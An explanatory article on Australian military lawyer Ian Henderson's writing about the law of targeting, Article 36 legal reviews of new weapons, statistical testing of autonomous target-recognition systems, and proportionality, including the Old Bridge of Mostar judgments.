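# Ian Henderson on Article 36 weapons reviews and the law of autonomous warfare

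## Ian Henderson's career and the rules of targeting

Ian Henderson is an Australian military lawyer who writes on the law of targeting, the rules on what armed forces may attack and how. These rules are part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and is also called the law of armed conflict. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Henderson has spent most of his career in the Royal Australian Air Force. From about 2010, he and several co-authors began applying the same rules to aircraft with no pilot aboard and to weapons that choose their own targets.

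Three of the rules come up throughout his work. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives, which are objects that an enemy may lawfully attack because of their nature, location, purpose or use. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precautions in attack are the steps that Article 57 of the Protocol requires of those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack.

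### Career

Henderson joined the air force in July 1990, while studying law at Monash University, and began his first full-time posting in April 1993, according to Just Security's *Ian Scott Henderson*, an undated author profile. He deployed to East Timor in 1999 and to Afghanistan in 2002. In 2003 he was the senior Australian legal officer in the Combined Air Operations Centre in the Middle East, the headquarters that ran the coalition's air campaign against Iraq. He later co-wrote a 2011 article about that work, on legal support to commanders in operations Bastille and Falconer, the Australian names for the deployment and the fighting. The article appears in a co-author's publication list, the University of Adelaide's *Mr Duncan Blake*.

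He earned a doctorate in law from the University of Melbourne in 2008, and by 2009 he was Deputy Director of the Asia-Pacific Centre for Military Law. He was still a wing commander when he presented *Drones and the use of force under international law* (2010). In 2011 he became a Member of the Order of Australia for service in military law. The profile, which must be later than that award, describes him as a group captain and Director of the Military Law Centre, responsible for training Australian military lawyers and commanders. It also lists, without dates, a posting as a senior military prosecutor and a two-year loan to United States Central Command as an adviser on the law of armed conflict.

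Henderson's latest post is uncertain. The most recent affiliation in readily available public sources is the University of Adelaide, given in the journal International Law Studies' list of its authors from 2015 to January 2021. The post that the profile describes as current is probably long out of date. The Law Society of NSW's *Captain Ian Campbell* (2025) records that by October 2025 Campbell, a navy officer, was directing the Military Legal Training Centre in Sydney, which trains the defence force's lawyers.

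### The 2009 book

Henderson's main work is *The Contemporary Law of Targeting* (2009). It starts from the observation that the hardest disagreements about targeting are over what counts as a lawful target and how much collateral damage is proportionate, and it has a part on each. Part I, on lawful targets, has chapters on objects, people, and "effects-based operations", in which planners choose targets for their wider effect on the enemy and so tend to choose contested ones. A further chapter covers whether a belligerent may attack a different range of targets when the United Nations Security Council has authorized its part in the conflict.

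Part II covers how an attack on a lawful target must proceed, with chapters on precautions and proportionality. In the last chapter before the conclusions, "Who owns the bomb?", Henderson sets out a process for assigning legal responsibility when many people have contributed to one targeting decision.

Jürgen Bröhmer, reviewing the book for an Australian and New Zealand military law journal, expected it to be the standard text "for the time being". None of the book's chapter titles mentions autonomous weapons, but it is indirectly relevant to them because judging whether a machine could attack lawfully first requires an account of what a lawful attack involves.

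### Article 36 and the review of new weapons

Most of the law of targeting applies during a war, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also applies in peacetime. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. Lawyers call this an Article 36 review.

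The International Committee of the Red Cross's handbook, *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), treats a weapon as new if it is new to the state, however old the technology. The duty to review therefore covers off-the-shelf purchases and existing weapons after a modification that alters their function. It also covers an unchanged weapon if the state has since joined a treaty that may affect its legality. Russell Buchan, an international lawyer at the University of Reading, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) that the duty begins with the earliest study of a weapon, though a light review is enough at that stage. A state that buys a weapon must also do its own review rather than rely on the seller's.

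Buchan counts any equipment with a direct effect on a force's offensive capability as a "means of warfare." He would therefore require a review of Lavender, the Israeli system that marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets, even though people make the final decision to strike. He would not require a review of software that only maps terrain.

How often an autonomous weapon must be reviewed is disputed. Australia's official guide of 2024 extends the review across the weapon's whole life, from inception to service in the field. Buchan thinks this goes further than Article 36 requires, because a weapon becomes new again only when it changes materially. Altering defensive software so that it pursues an attacker into the attacker's own networks would count as a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. His test is easy to apply when engineers make a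 change on a known date, but harder when a system keeps learning in service, because someone has to notice a change before judging whether it was material. The question is still unresolved in Australia, whose government convened expert meetings on such reviews in 2023, 2024 and 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) discusses the latest meeting.

The reviewer first asks whether a treaty or a rule of customary law specifically prohibits or restricts the weapon. If not, the reviewer asks whether its normal or expected use would comply with the general rules, such as the bans on unnecessary suffering and on weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Where no rule covers the case, the ICRC would have the reviewer turn to the Martens clause, which refers to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". Buchan doubts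 that state practice supports using the clause as a separate test and treats it as an aid to interpreting the other rules. The reviewer need not foresee every misuse, since almost any weapon can be used unlawfully.

Henderson's own treatment of the subject is an article that he wrote with Alan Backstrom, an engineer: *New capabilities in warfare*, which appeared in the summer 2012 issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross* and went online in April 2013. One of its notes sorts prohibitions into three kinds:

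- The law bans some weapons outright. Biological weapons are an example, and so is any weapon that in all circumstances causes unnecessary suffering.
- It bans others because of their designed purpose. Lasers are generally lawful, but a state may not use one designed to blind people permanently.
- It leaves other weapons lawful and bans particular uses of them. Incendiary weapons are lawful in themselves, yet no one may drop them from the air on a military objective inside a concentration of civilians.

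Another note applies the scheme to swords. No treaty bans them specifically, so a reviewer would have to ask whether they cause unnecessary suffering.

A reviewer refuses a weapon that is banned outright, but can approve a lawful weapon that has unlawful uses on conditions, which then go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which a commander could hardly use lawfully against a target among civilians but might use lawfully elsewhere. Almost all the disputes about autonomous weapons concern lawful weapons with unlawful uses. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, and whether one can distinguish a soldier from a farmer may depend on where, when and against whom a commander sends it.

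More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to carry out the reviews it requires, according to figures that Buchan cites. The United States and Israel are not parties, but both conduct reviews, the United States expressly as a matter of policy. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders can seldom judge their quality. Backstrom and Henderson warn that secrecy also causes problems within governments, because the details of a weapon are often so highly classified and compartmentalised that lawyers, engineers and operators have trouble sharing the knowledge they need to pool.

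### Six steps of a lawful attack

A lawyer reviewing a weapon that takes over part of targeting has to know what targeting involves. Backstrom and Henderson reduce it to six legal steps. Suppose an air force wants to destroy a radar on a hill near a village.

1. *Collect information about the target.* Analysts study satellite images and record the radar's transmissions.
2. *Analyse the information to decide whether the target is lawful at the time of the attack.* A radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles is a military objective. One that only directs airliners is not, unless the enemy also puts it to military use. The timing matters as well, since the enemy may have abandoned the site last week.
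3. *Work out the incidental effects and take feasible precautions to reduce them.* If fragments could reach a farmhouse, the planners might choose a smaller warhead or an hour when the house is empty.
4. *Weigh the civilian harm that remains against the military advantage.* Here the advantage is that of the attack as a whole, an understanding that Australia formally declared in relation to the Protocol. Destroying the radar may matter little in itself and a great deal to the forty aircraft that follow. What standard a commander has to meet in this judgement is the subject of Henderson and Reece's *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law* (2018).
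5. *Use the weapon so that its effects fall on the target.* The crew releases the bomb against the radar, with a guidance system able to hit it.
6. *Keep watching, and cancel or suspend the attack if the expected civilian harm becomes disproportionate.* A bus stops beside the radar. Under Article 57 the attacker must also call off the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective after all.

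A conventional bomb is used only in the fifth step. People do the rest, often in different buildings and over several days, so a review of the bomb can concentrate on its accuracy and effects. A weapon that recognises radars by itself also performs the second step, and perhaps the first and the sixth. Its reviewer has to ask whether the weapon, together with the limits people have set for it, can do what the law requires at each of those steps. How to test that is as much an engineering question as a legal one.

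### Remotely operated, automated and autonomous weapons

The 2012 article divides weapons by how much of this work a person still does. A remotely operated weapon is controlled by a person from a distance. In the radar example, a pilot hundreds of kilometres away watches a video feed and releases a missile. Backstrom and Henderson point to a body of writing that treats such a weapon as legally like any other, despite the distance between operator and target. Some devices that look like robots are remotely operated too. The notes describe a South Korean border gun that detects heat and motion and alerts a command centre, where an operator decides whether to fire.

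An automated weapon fires by itself when it detects preset conditions, whereas an automatic weapon, such as a machine gun, keeps firing while someone holds the trigger. The landmine is the oldest familiar example of an automated weapon and shows the danger, because a footstep can set it off whether the person is a civilian or a soldier. Against the radar, an automated weapon might be a missile that flies to a set area and dives on any transmitter with a particular signal.

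The article defines an autonomous weapon as one that can learn or adapt its functioning as circumstances change, and can search for, select and attack targets. The part about learning comes from a speech that Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, gave at San Remo in September 2011.

Later definitions of autonomous weapons often leave out the ability to learn. The Australian Human Rights Commission notes in a submission that there is still no internationally agreed definition, and it adopts the definition of weapons that "independently select and attack targets". Buchan likewise speaks of systems that select and engage targets without further human intervention, and he treats learning while in service as an additional difficulty that only some of them present.

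The change reclassifies some real weapons. The missile that dives on a matching radar signal does not learn, so it is automated under the 2012 wording but arguably autonomous under the current one. The article's own examples do not fit its definition neatly. One note describes a munition that detects a T-72 tank, ignores it as a low priority and flies on until it finds a mobile missile launcher. A fixed ranking of targets would be enough to produce that behaviour. It is therefore safer to check which of the six steps a weapon performs, and whether it can change after the review, than to rely on its label. Much of what Backstrom and Henderson wrote about automated weapons applies to systems now called autonomous.

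The three classes sort weapons by who or what fires, so they also leave out systems such as Lavender, which carry out the first two steps, finding and classifying targets, and pass the results to people. An ordinary aircraft with a pilot on board could carry out a strike based on those results, and the strike would still depend on a machine's classification of who is an enemy.

### Principal works

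- 2009: *The Contemporary Law of Targeting*, by Henderson alone.
- 2012: *New capabilities in warfare*, with Alan Backstrom.
- 2014: "Unmanned Aerial Vehicles: Do They Pose Legal Challenges?", a book chapter with Bryan Cavan.
- 2017: "Remote and Autonomous Warfare Systems: Precautions in Attack and Individual Accountability", a book chapter with Patrick Keane and Josh Liddy.
- 2018: *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, with Kate Reece.

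## How a weapons review tests target recognition

In their contribution to the *New technologies and warfare* issue of the International Review of the Red Cross (2012), Backstrom, an automotive quality engineer, and Henderson begin with how weapons have changed. A lawyer can review a sword more or less by looking at it and checking whether any rule bans it. If none does, whether it is used lawfully depends on the person holding it. A badly weighted blade makes no legal difference, but a badly made crossbow might, because it may shoot to the left of its sights and hit the wrong person. The fault may lie in the design or in a workshop's failure to follow it. Artillery magnifies small differences between batches over a longer range, and guided weapons have aiming mechanisms that do not depend solely on the operator.

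Reviewers must rely on engineering evidence to determine whether a weapon that selects its own targets will attack soldiers or farmers, because inspecting the weapon cannot show this. Backstrom and Henderson conclude that lawyers must help design the tests and know how to read the results.

### A recognition system with three modes

Their main example is an imaginary "artificial intelligence target recognition system" that scans the battlefield for potential targets. Nobody programs it with a list of features. It learns the characteristics of targets that people have previously approved for attack, and with time it gets better at discarding unlikely candidates and defeating camouflage. An armed force could use it in three ways:

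- **Raw-data mode.** The operator sees a simplified picture of likely targets and decides whether to attack. The underlying images and recordings of intercepted conversations remain available for checking.
- **Probabilities-only mode.** The operator still decides, but sees only analysed data. A symbol marks a vehicle, with three figures beside it: a 99 per cent probability that it has one human rider, a 75 per cent probability that the body matches Colonel John Smith's, and a 90 per cent probability that the voice does.
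- **Autonomous mode.** The system itself decides whether to attack. Connected to a weapon, it becomes an autonomous weapon.

The software could be the same in all three modes, but a reviewer would have to test different things in each. In raw-data mode, the reviewer tests the person and the machine together, since the person may catch the machine's mistakes. In probabilities-only mode, the operator has little basis for disputing the figures. The operator can wait for better numbers but cannot see whether the rider has his hands up, though Backstrom and Henderson expressly set aside the possibility that Smith is wounded or surrendering. In practice, this mode may be closer to autonomous operation than the presence of a human decision-maker suggests.

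The article also does not explain how an operator should combine 75 per cent with 90 per cent. Suppose that the odds were even that the rider was Smith before any measurement, that each figure was calculated from those even odds, and that the two matches err independently. The body match then gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of Smith and the voice match gives 9 to 1, which multiply to 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. If Smith was initially one of ten equally likely riders, the same evidence gives 75 per cent. If both matches depend on one poor sensor, the second may add almost nothing. An operator who sees only the symbol and the figures cannot tell which of these situations applies.

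The system learns from targets that people have approved, and those targets were not necessarily lawful. If analysts have regularly mistaken one kind of civilian vehicle for a military one, the system will learn the same mistake.

### "Reasonable belief" as a percentage

The law does not demand certainty about a target. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the attacker could reasonably believe that an object was contributing to military action, and some states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty". Backstrom and Henderson presume that a programmer would have to turn such a phrase into a statistical probability, such as 95 per cent. The system would compare new data with a target profile built from field experience, and accept an object as a target only if the match was close enough.

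The programmer must make a separate allowance for sensor error. If the measurement is uncertain by 1 percentage point either way, the match has to be at least 96 per cent. If it is uncertain by 10 points, the match would have to reach 105 per cent, so the system can never meet the threshold. Its software would then prevent it from firing on its own, but it could still direct another sensor to the object or alert an operator.

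A higher match threshold makes the system less likely to accept an unlawful target but more likely to miss a lawful one. In another of their examples, experience has shown that a 90 per cent match reliably confirms a certain type of target, and the new data match at 81 per cent. Common sense is enough to judge a match of 100 or 30 per cent, but not one of 81 per cent.

This arithmetic works only if the degree of match can be treated as the probability that the target is lawful, and the two can differ greatly. A civilian lorry may match the profile of an army lorry at 98 per cent because the army bought the same model. Backstrom and Henderson rely on field experience to relate the two, so the percentage is only as reliable as that experience and applies only to places like those where the armed force acquired it.

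Lawyers object instead that there may be no single number to find. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) shows how widely states differ in the certainty they require. The United Kingdom gives a possible civilian the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond speculation. Of these standards, only Norway's translates readily into a percentage, and it is barely above 50. Sari considers the search for a fixed threshold "misconceived" because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk from a mistake. He finds the same idea in Henderson's 2009 book.

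That is a good argument against using 95 per cent everywhere, but it does not rule out a figure that varies with the circumstances. A commander could require 99 per cent near a town and accept less in an empty desert. Sari himself describes operators setting the required level of certainty before they launch a weapon. Backstrom and Henderson do not seem committed to one figure either, since they end by suggesting sets of equations whose inputs would include the expected military advantage, the sensors' uncertainty and the risk to civilians.

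The ICRC's objection, as Sari reports it, is harder to meet: the status of a person or object depends on context and values that no quantitative formula can capture. This is plainly true of some targets. Whether a farmer with a rifle is taking a direct part in hostilities depends partly on what the legal category means, which cannot be settled with a better camera. The objection is much less true of a military radar. Sari discusses the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives on radar signals that match a stored library of hostile air-defence systems. The signal it detects is the feature that defines the category. He contrasts this with a hypothetical use of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition, to search for several types of target. Such a weapon would rely on learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones. A number can therefore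 usefully express "reasonable belief" where a lawful target has a distinctive physical signature, but it becomes less meaningful as the connection between appearance and legal status weakens.

### Faults in specification, design and manufacture

A weapon may go wrong because of faulty specification, design or manufacture, and age, storage, weather and terrain can also affect it. Backstrom and Henderson illustrate a faulty specification with an anti-vehicle mine that is meant not to explode under a person. Setting it to fire under a load of 150 kilograms would not ensure this, even though hardly anyone weighs that much, because people press much harder on the ground when they run. According to figures they quote from a German anti-landmine group, an eight-year-old boy weighing 30 kilograms exerts 146 kilograms of force when he runs downhill in shoes. A barefoot nine-year-old girl weighing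 40 kilograms exerts 167, and a running man 213.

The mine would pass a test of whether it fires at 150 kilograms. The mistake was in the specification, which used weight as a substitute for "vehicle". A recognition system can fail in the same way if it learns to identify military trucks by their colour, or by the roads they were on in its training images. A reviewer has to check that the specification matches what the law requires before checking that the weapon meets it.

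### How many trials are enough

Reliability is the probability, stated at a given confidence level, that a system performs its intended function. An engineer therefore cannot simply call a system reliable or unreliable, and one successful demonstration shows very little. Backstrom and Henderson warn against responding to a tight budget by running fewer tests and assuming that the results are still useful. Tests that do not reach the required confidence level may only mislead. That level should be higher for a recognition system, whose failure may kill civilians, than for a tracer bullet, which is only a nuisance if it does not light up.

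The article gives no figures for the number of tests, but a reviewer can calculate them with a standard method. To have 95 per cent confidence that a system is at least 95 per cent reliable, the reviewer needs 59 independent trials without a failure. A system that was exactly 95 per cent reliable would pass *n* trials in a row with probability 0.95 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5 per cent at 59 trials. Showing 99 per cent reliability at the same confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. If the system fails once in the 59 trials, the test has not shown the required reliability. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 trials from the start.

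A missile that fails one time in ten has about a 35 per cent chance of passing ten trials in a row, so ten trials are a weak test, even for an expensive missile.

These figures also hold only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Three hundred pictures of one tank on one sunny afternoon are much closer to one independent trial than to 299. A note in *New capabilities in warfare* cites a 2008 American study which found that automatic recognition systems worked in the laboratory but proved unreliable with real data. Machine learning has improved recognition a great deal since then, but a test on clean data is still weak evidence of how a system will handle smoke, damaged vehicles or a hiding enemy.

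### What 95 per cent reliability means in the field

Backstrom and Henderson take a 95 per cent functioning rate from an American study of whether munitions explode. They write that, applied to target recognition, this rate corresponds to a weapon that fires at an unlawful target one time in twenty, and they ask whether that would be acceptable. The comparison usefully shows that a failure rate tolerable for duds may be too high for mistaken attacks. But the calculation is incomplete, and the true figure could be much worse.

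The two rates that matter are sensitivity, the share of lawful targets that the system recognises, and specificity, the share of everything else that it correctly leaves alone. The article mentions the trade-off between them but does not work out its consequences, which depend heavily on how common lawful targets are. The following illustration, which is not from the article, shows average results for a system with 95 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity that examines 1,000 objects.

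| Lawful targets among 1,000 objects | Lawful targets selected | Unlawful targets selected | Unlawful share of all selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 49.75 | 91% |

With these rates, "one in twenty" is right only if half of the objects are lawful targets. That could be roughly true of an armoured column on an empty plain, or of a test range where engineers have placed equal numbers of tanks and lorries. If only 50 objects in 1,000 are lawful targets, half of the objects the system selects are unlawful targets, although it is just as accurate as before. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.7 per cent to bring the unlawful share back down to one in twenty. Demonstrating that at 95 per cent confidence, with no failures allowed, would take more than 1,100 independent trials on objects that the weapon must not attack.

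Backstrom and Henderson accept a higher rate of false alarms from a system if a person independently reviews each one. Even so, if the reviewer of those 50-in-1,000 selections rejected nine out of ten unlawful targets and never rejected a lawful one, about one approved target in eleven would still be unlawful. The number of observations also matters. Backstrom and Henderson quote a warning from an American report on the Patriot air-defence missile that, with observations "in the millions", even very rare failures could lead to attacks on friendly forces. An error rate of one in 10,000 would produce a hundred mistaken selections over a million observations of protected objects.

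A single reliability figure is not enough for a reviewer. The test report should state sensitivity and specificity separately, and the reviewer also needs an estimate of what else will be in the area where the weapon will operate.

### Proposed remedies

Backstrom and Henderson want lawyers to help set the tests instead of waiting for the results. Legal requirements would have to be "testable, quantifiable, measurable, and reasonable", a phrase they take from an American study of weapons testing. An instruction to respect medical vehicles is too vague to test, but an engineer can test a requirement that the system reject ambulances as targets by day and by night, with mud over part of the emblem, at no more than a stated error rate. This approach would also ease the problem of secrecy a little, since a lawyer can write the requirement and read the result without seeing the whole design. It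 helps less when a state buys a finished weapon, because the manufacturer may refuse to disclose enough about its encrypted software for the buyer to judge it.

Their second proposal is to use the system at first with a human operator who approves every attack, and to analyse the records afterwards until they support a statistical judgement. How useful those records are depends on what the operator sees. An operator in raw-data mode can judge each target independently, but one in probabilities-only mode has little else to go on and will mostly agree with the machine, so their agreement proves little. Somebody must also examine a sample of the objects that the system rejected, because the records will not otherwise reveal the targets it missed.

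If a state cannot afford enough tests, Backstrom and Henderson would restrict the weapon's approved uses until field experience gives enough confidence in it. This is sensible, but the field evidence will cover only the restricted uses, so a year of good results against ships on the open sea would not justify using the weapon in a harbour.

Backstrom and Henderson then quote, but do not answer, an objection that could undermine the whole testing programme. *Technology Horizons*, a US Air Force study, pointed out that a highly adaptive system can face so many possible inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. It called such systems "inherently unverifiable by today's methods" and added that an adversary might field them anyway.

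A partial answer is that statistical testing does not require trying every case. The 299 trials in the earlier calculation are enough whether a system has a thousand possible states or a trillion, provided that the trials are a fair sample of the situations it will meet. That condition is very hard to satisfy in war because the enemy has some control over those situations. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that a recognition system mistakes it for a military transport. He also worries that engineers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". A long enough record makes luck an unlikely explanation of the results, but without knowing why the network behaves as it does, engineers have no strong reason to expect the same results in conditions that nobody tested.

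Learning in service adds a further problem, because the weapon may no longer be the system that passed the test. The Strategist's *Modernising defence must respect international humanitarian law* criticises Article 36 reviews on this ground, arguing that later learning could make an earlier approval redundant. Powell, in *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, reports an expert's view that designers mostly build AI-powered weapons that do not learn from their engagements, because such learning would be far too risky. A system that learns only before deployment is easier to review than the one Backstrom and Henderson imagined. Software updates still raise a milder form of the problem, since evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next.

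### Recent practice

Reviewers have since adopted much of this approach. Buchan writes that reviewers need not be technologists, but they must be able to understand test results, computer modelling and how a system was trained, and will have to work closely with technical experts. In his view, those experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may restrict it to defensive use or stable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If those conditions are impossible or inadequate, the state must not field the weapon. In their 2012 article, Backstrom and Henderson ask mainly for evidence that a system works. Buchan is stricter in that he also requires an explanation of why it works.

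The first two of Australia's expert meetings took place in Sydney, in March 2023 and April 2024. In *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024) report that participants from Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, the United States and four European countries attended the second. The participants compared national practice and discussed multidisciplinary reviews, the security of autonomous weapons, the role of industry and how much information states should share. All of these topics are relevant to the problems Backstrom and Henderson identified. But none of the eight themes Wolf and colleagues list is specifically about how much testing is enough or what error rate a reviewer should accept.

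The government worked with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security on the third meeting, held in Geneva in 2025, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, a Lieber Institute post drawing on a talk at a conference that year, advises states that they may have to vary their usual procedure for AI. It also announces a forthcoming guide to good practice by several specialists, some of whom also wrote the report on the 2024 meeting.

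Australia's defence department has since adopted an AI policy that commits it to Article 36 reviews of AI in weapon systems. The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) welcomes the commitment but finds that the policy "reads more like a statement of intent". To put the policy into practice, the department must decide what error rates it can accept for particular weapons in particular places, and pay for enough trials to measure them.

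## How expected civilian harm is judged, and whether a machine could do it

An attack could be unlawful even if the weapon's recognition system never mistook a bus for a tank, because the tank might be parked beside a bus full of civilians. Whether such an attack is lawful depends on proportionality, the fourth of the six steps.

Under Additional Protocol I, the harm to be considered is loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects, and the military advantage must be "concrete and direct". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so unforeseeable deaths do not by themselves make an attack unlawful, and an attack that kills nobody by luck may still have been unlawful to launch.

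### Comparing lives with military advantage

Suppose planners expect a strike on a command post to kill three civilians and disrupt the enemy's orders for two days. They can estimate each effect, but they cannot subtract one from the other. Henderson discussed this comparison of unlike values in his 2009 book, and a note in *New capabilities in warfare* returns to it. The military advantage is not an exact quantity, the evaluation is likely to differ from person to person, and complying with this part of the law is "part art and not just pure science". The experts who reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor had the same difficulty. Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, quotes their remark that one cannot easily assess the value of innocent lives against the capture of a military objective.

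Some comparisons need no common unit. If a smaller bomb would disrupt the command post just as much and kill one person instead of three, it is clearly the better choice. A commander who would accept three deaths for one command post cannot consistently refuse two for another of equal value. Such comparisons can reveal a bad decision, but they do not show when harm becomes excessive.

Casualty ratios do not show it either. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) reports that in December 2023 an Israeli military spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, described a ratio of two Palestinian civilians killed for every Hamas fighter as "tremendously positive". He may have meant the proportionality of the whole war under the UN Charter, as JURIST acknowledges. The ratio is close to useless for judging a particular attack, because it adds up deaths over a campaign,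 counts actual rather than expected deaths, and uses the number of fighters killed as the measure of military advantage. A strike on an unguarded ammunition depot might kill no fighters and still bring a large military advantage.

### The "reasonable military commander"

No formula settles the matter, so Henderson and Reece argue that a court or an investigator should assess the decision by the standard of the "reasonable military commander", a phrase that does not appear in the relevant article of the Protocol. The duty itself belongs to whoever plans, decides on or carries out the attack, even if that person is not a commander. If a defence minister approves a strike, the minister owes the duty, and on this view an investigator would compare the minister's decision with that of a reasonable commander.

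Henderson and Reece favour a standard based on a person because the test is not mechanical. They quote a passage about how philosophers and jurists have discussed proportionality for centuries without producing definitions that answer concrete questions. The answers depend on the circumstances, and the people who must give them lack knowledge and are under pressure. Henderson and Reece also find little help in the case law or in most military manuals, which only recite the rule, but they make an exception for the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*.

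They are among those who credit the experts' report on the NATO bombing with creating the "reasonable commander" standard, but *Empathy at War*, a chapter in a book on errors in combat, traces the phrase back at least to the 1970s. The chapter's rationale for the standard is that asking what a reasonable commander would have done forces the assessor to take the commander's perspective, whereas asking whether the act was reasonable does not. The chapter discusses Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops laid waste to northern Norway in 1944. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of this one because he could honestly have believed that Soviet forces were about to pursue him, although they were not.

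One objection is that someone who judges an attack from the commander's position may overlook the civilians' perspective. *Empathy at War* cites experiments in which power made people less likely to take the perspective of others, and a commander choosing targets has great power over others. It also cites the philosopher David Luban, who distinguishes lawyers who start from armed conflict and treat military necessity as axiomatic from lawyers who start from human dignity. A standard named after a commander seems to favour the military side. Henderson and Reece could reply that a reasonable commander is not necessarily a typical one, so judges need not accept whatever officers usually do. In the *Galić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected, without referring to a commander.

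The complaint that the standard is vague is harder to answer. Hasson and Slama (2023), in *IHL's Reasonable Military Commander Standard and Culture*, point to empirical studies in which cultural considerations affected how people assessed proportionality. Two commanders from different countries might therefore disagree about the same strike without either being unreasonable. *‘Excessive’ ambiguity* (2013) calls on states to develop institutional mechanisms and methods for making these assessments clearer. That seems right, because the standard requires officers to judge as a reasonable officer would but doesn't specify how many deaths are too many. It is therefore much more useful for condemning an outrageous decision afterwards than for guiding a difficult one beforehand.

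### The Old Bridge of Mostar

One of the few judgments to apply the test to a particular target concerns the sixteenth-century Old Bridge of Mostar, in Bosnia. On 8 November 1993 a tank of the HVO, the Bosnian Croat force, fired at the bridge all day, and by evening the bridge was close to collapse. The Bosnian army had been using it to move troops, food and equipment to the front line. Civilians in a Muslim enclave on the right bank of the river also used it.

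Tribess, in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Prlić et al*, reproduces the main passages of the judgments. In 2013 the trial judges found that the bridge was a military target, and that its loss cut off practically all the Bosnian army's means of supply there. They found that the loss also left the enclave almost totally isolated, made it impossible for residents to get food and medical supplies, and had a "very significant psychological impact". A majority held that the effect on civilians was disproportionate.

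Henderson and Reece think this conclusion was wrong because the judges counted two things that the rule leaves out, the inconvenience of using other supply routes and the stress of seeing the bridge destroyed. They accept that a worsening humanitarian situation can lead to deaths and injuries, but the judges did not identify any. They also object that the judges made strong findings about the bridge's military importance, then announced the result with almost no weighing. *Was the destruction of Old Mostar Bridge a war crime?* similarly objects that the judgment, which runs to some 2,000 pages and has 80 paragraphs on the bridge, does not explain how the judges weighed the various kinds of harm.

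The criticism of the reasoning is convincing, but "inconvenience" understates what the judges found. People who go long enough without food or medicine start to die. There were very few other routes, and a few days later the HVO destroyed the nearby Kamenica bridge, which ended all access across the river in Mostar. If the attackers already planned to do that, they could expect the isolation to be complete, and the resulting deaths would count under Henderson and Reece's own approach. The judges should have said how many people depended on the crossing, how long their supplies would last and what the attackers knew about this, because without those findings nobody can tell whether the result was right.

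Judge Antonetti argued in dissent that proportionality could not apply because the bridge, if it was a military objective, "quite simply had to be destroyed". This cannot be correct as a general rule, since proportionality exists to limit attacks on military objectives.

The Appeals Chamber reversed the finding about the bridge in November 2017, but on a narrower point. The charge was wanton destruction of property not justified by military necessity. The majority reasoned that destroying a military target offers a definite military advantage, so destroying the bridge could not in itself be wanton. The trial judges had not found that the attack destroyed any other property. The Appeals Chamber therefore did not decide whether fear, isolation or hunger belongs in the assessment, or whether the attack was disproportionate. Judge Pocar, dissenting, argued that a target can be a military objective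 without its destruction being necessary, and that military necessity can never justify a disproportionate attack because such an attack is already unlawful.

### Which harm counts

An attack often does much of its harm later and elsewhere, through what lawyers call indirect or "reverberating" effects. Henderson and Reece count this harm if it is an expected consequence of the attack, with no fixed limit of time or distance. They exclude harm that is too remote or "a mere possibility", as well as inconvenience, irritation, stress and fear.

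Backstrom and Henderson give the example of disabling an air traffic control system. If airliners are likely to crash, the expected deaths count, even though the attack itself may cause no physical damage. If controllers can land every aircraft safely and passengers only miss their holidays, none of the harms listed in the Protocol has occurred. A note in *New capabilities in warfare* leaves some harder cases open, including the effects on neutral states and on emergency medical flights. The death of a patient whose air ambulance cannot take off is as much a loss of life as the death of a passenger in a crash, so the two can differ only in how foreseeable they were.

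In *Some Reflections on the "Incidental Harm" Side of Proportionality Assessments*, Emanuela-Chiara Gillard argues for counting more indirect harm to civilians. Her article and Henderson and Reece's both grew out of a panel at an Israeli military conference on the law of armed conflict. Gillard gives the example of an attack that damages the electricity supply, so that water purification stops and disease spreads. She points out that the words "concrete and direct" restrict the military advantage, but no such words restrict the harm. A long chain of causes gives other events more chance to intervene, which makes the harm harder to foresee, but she does not think this is a reason to exclude harm that attackers can foresee.

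She also wants attackers to measure advantage and harm in the same way. If they count the advantage of an attack as a whole, they must count the harm from the whole attack. For example, unexploded cluster munitions may keep enemy troops out of an area for months. An attacker who claims that as an advantage must also count the civilians the munitions are likely to injure in those months.

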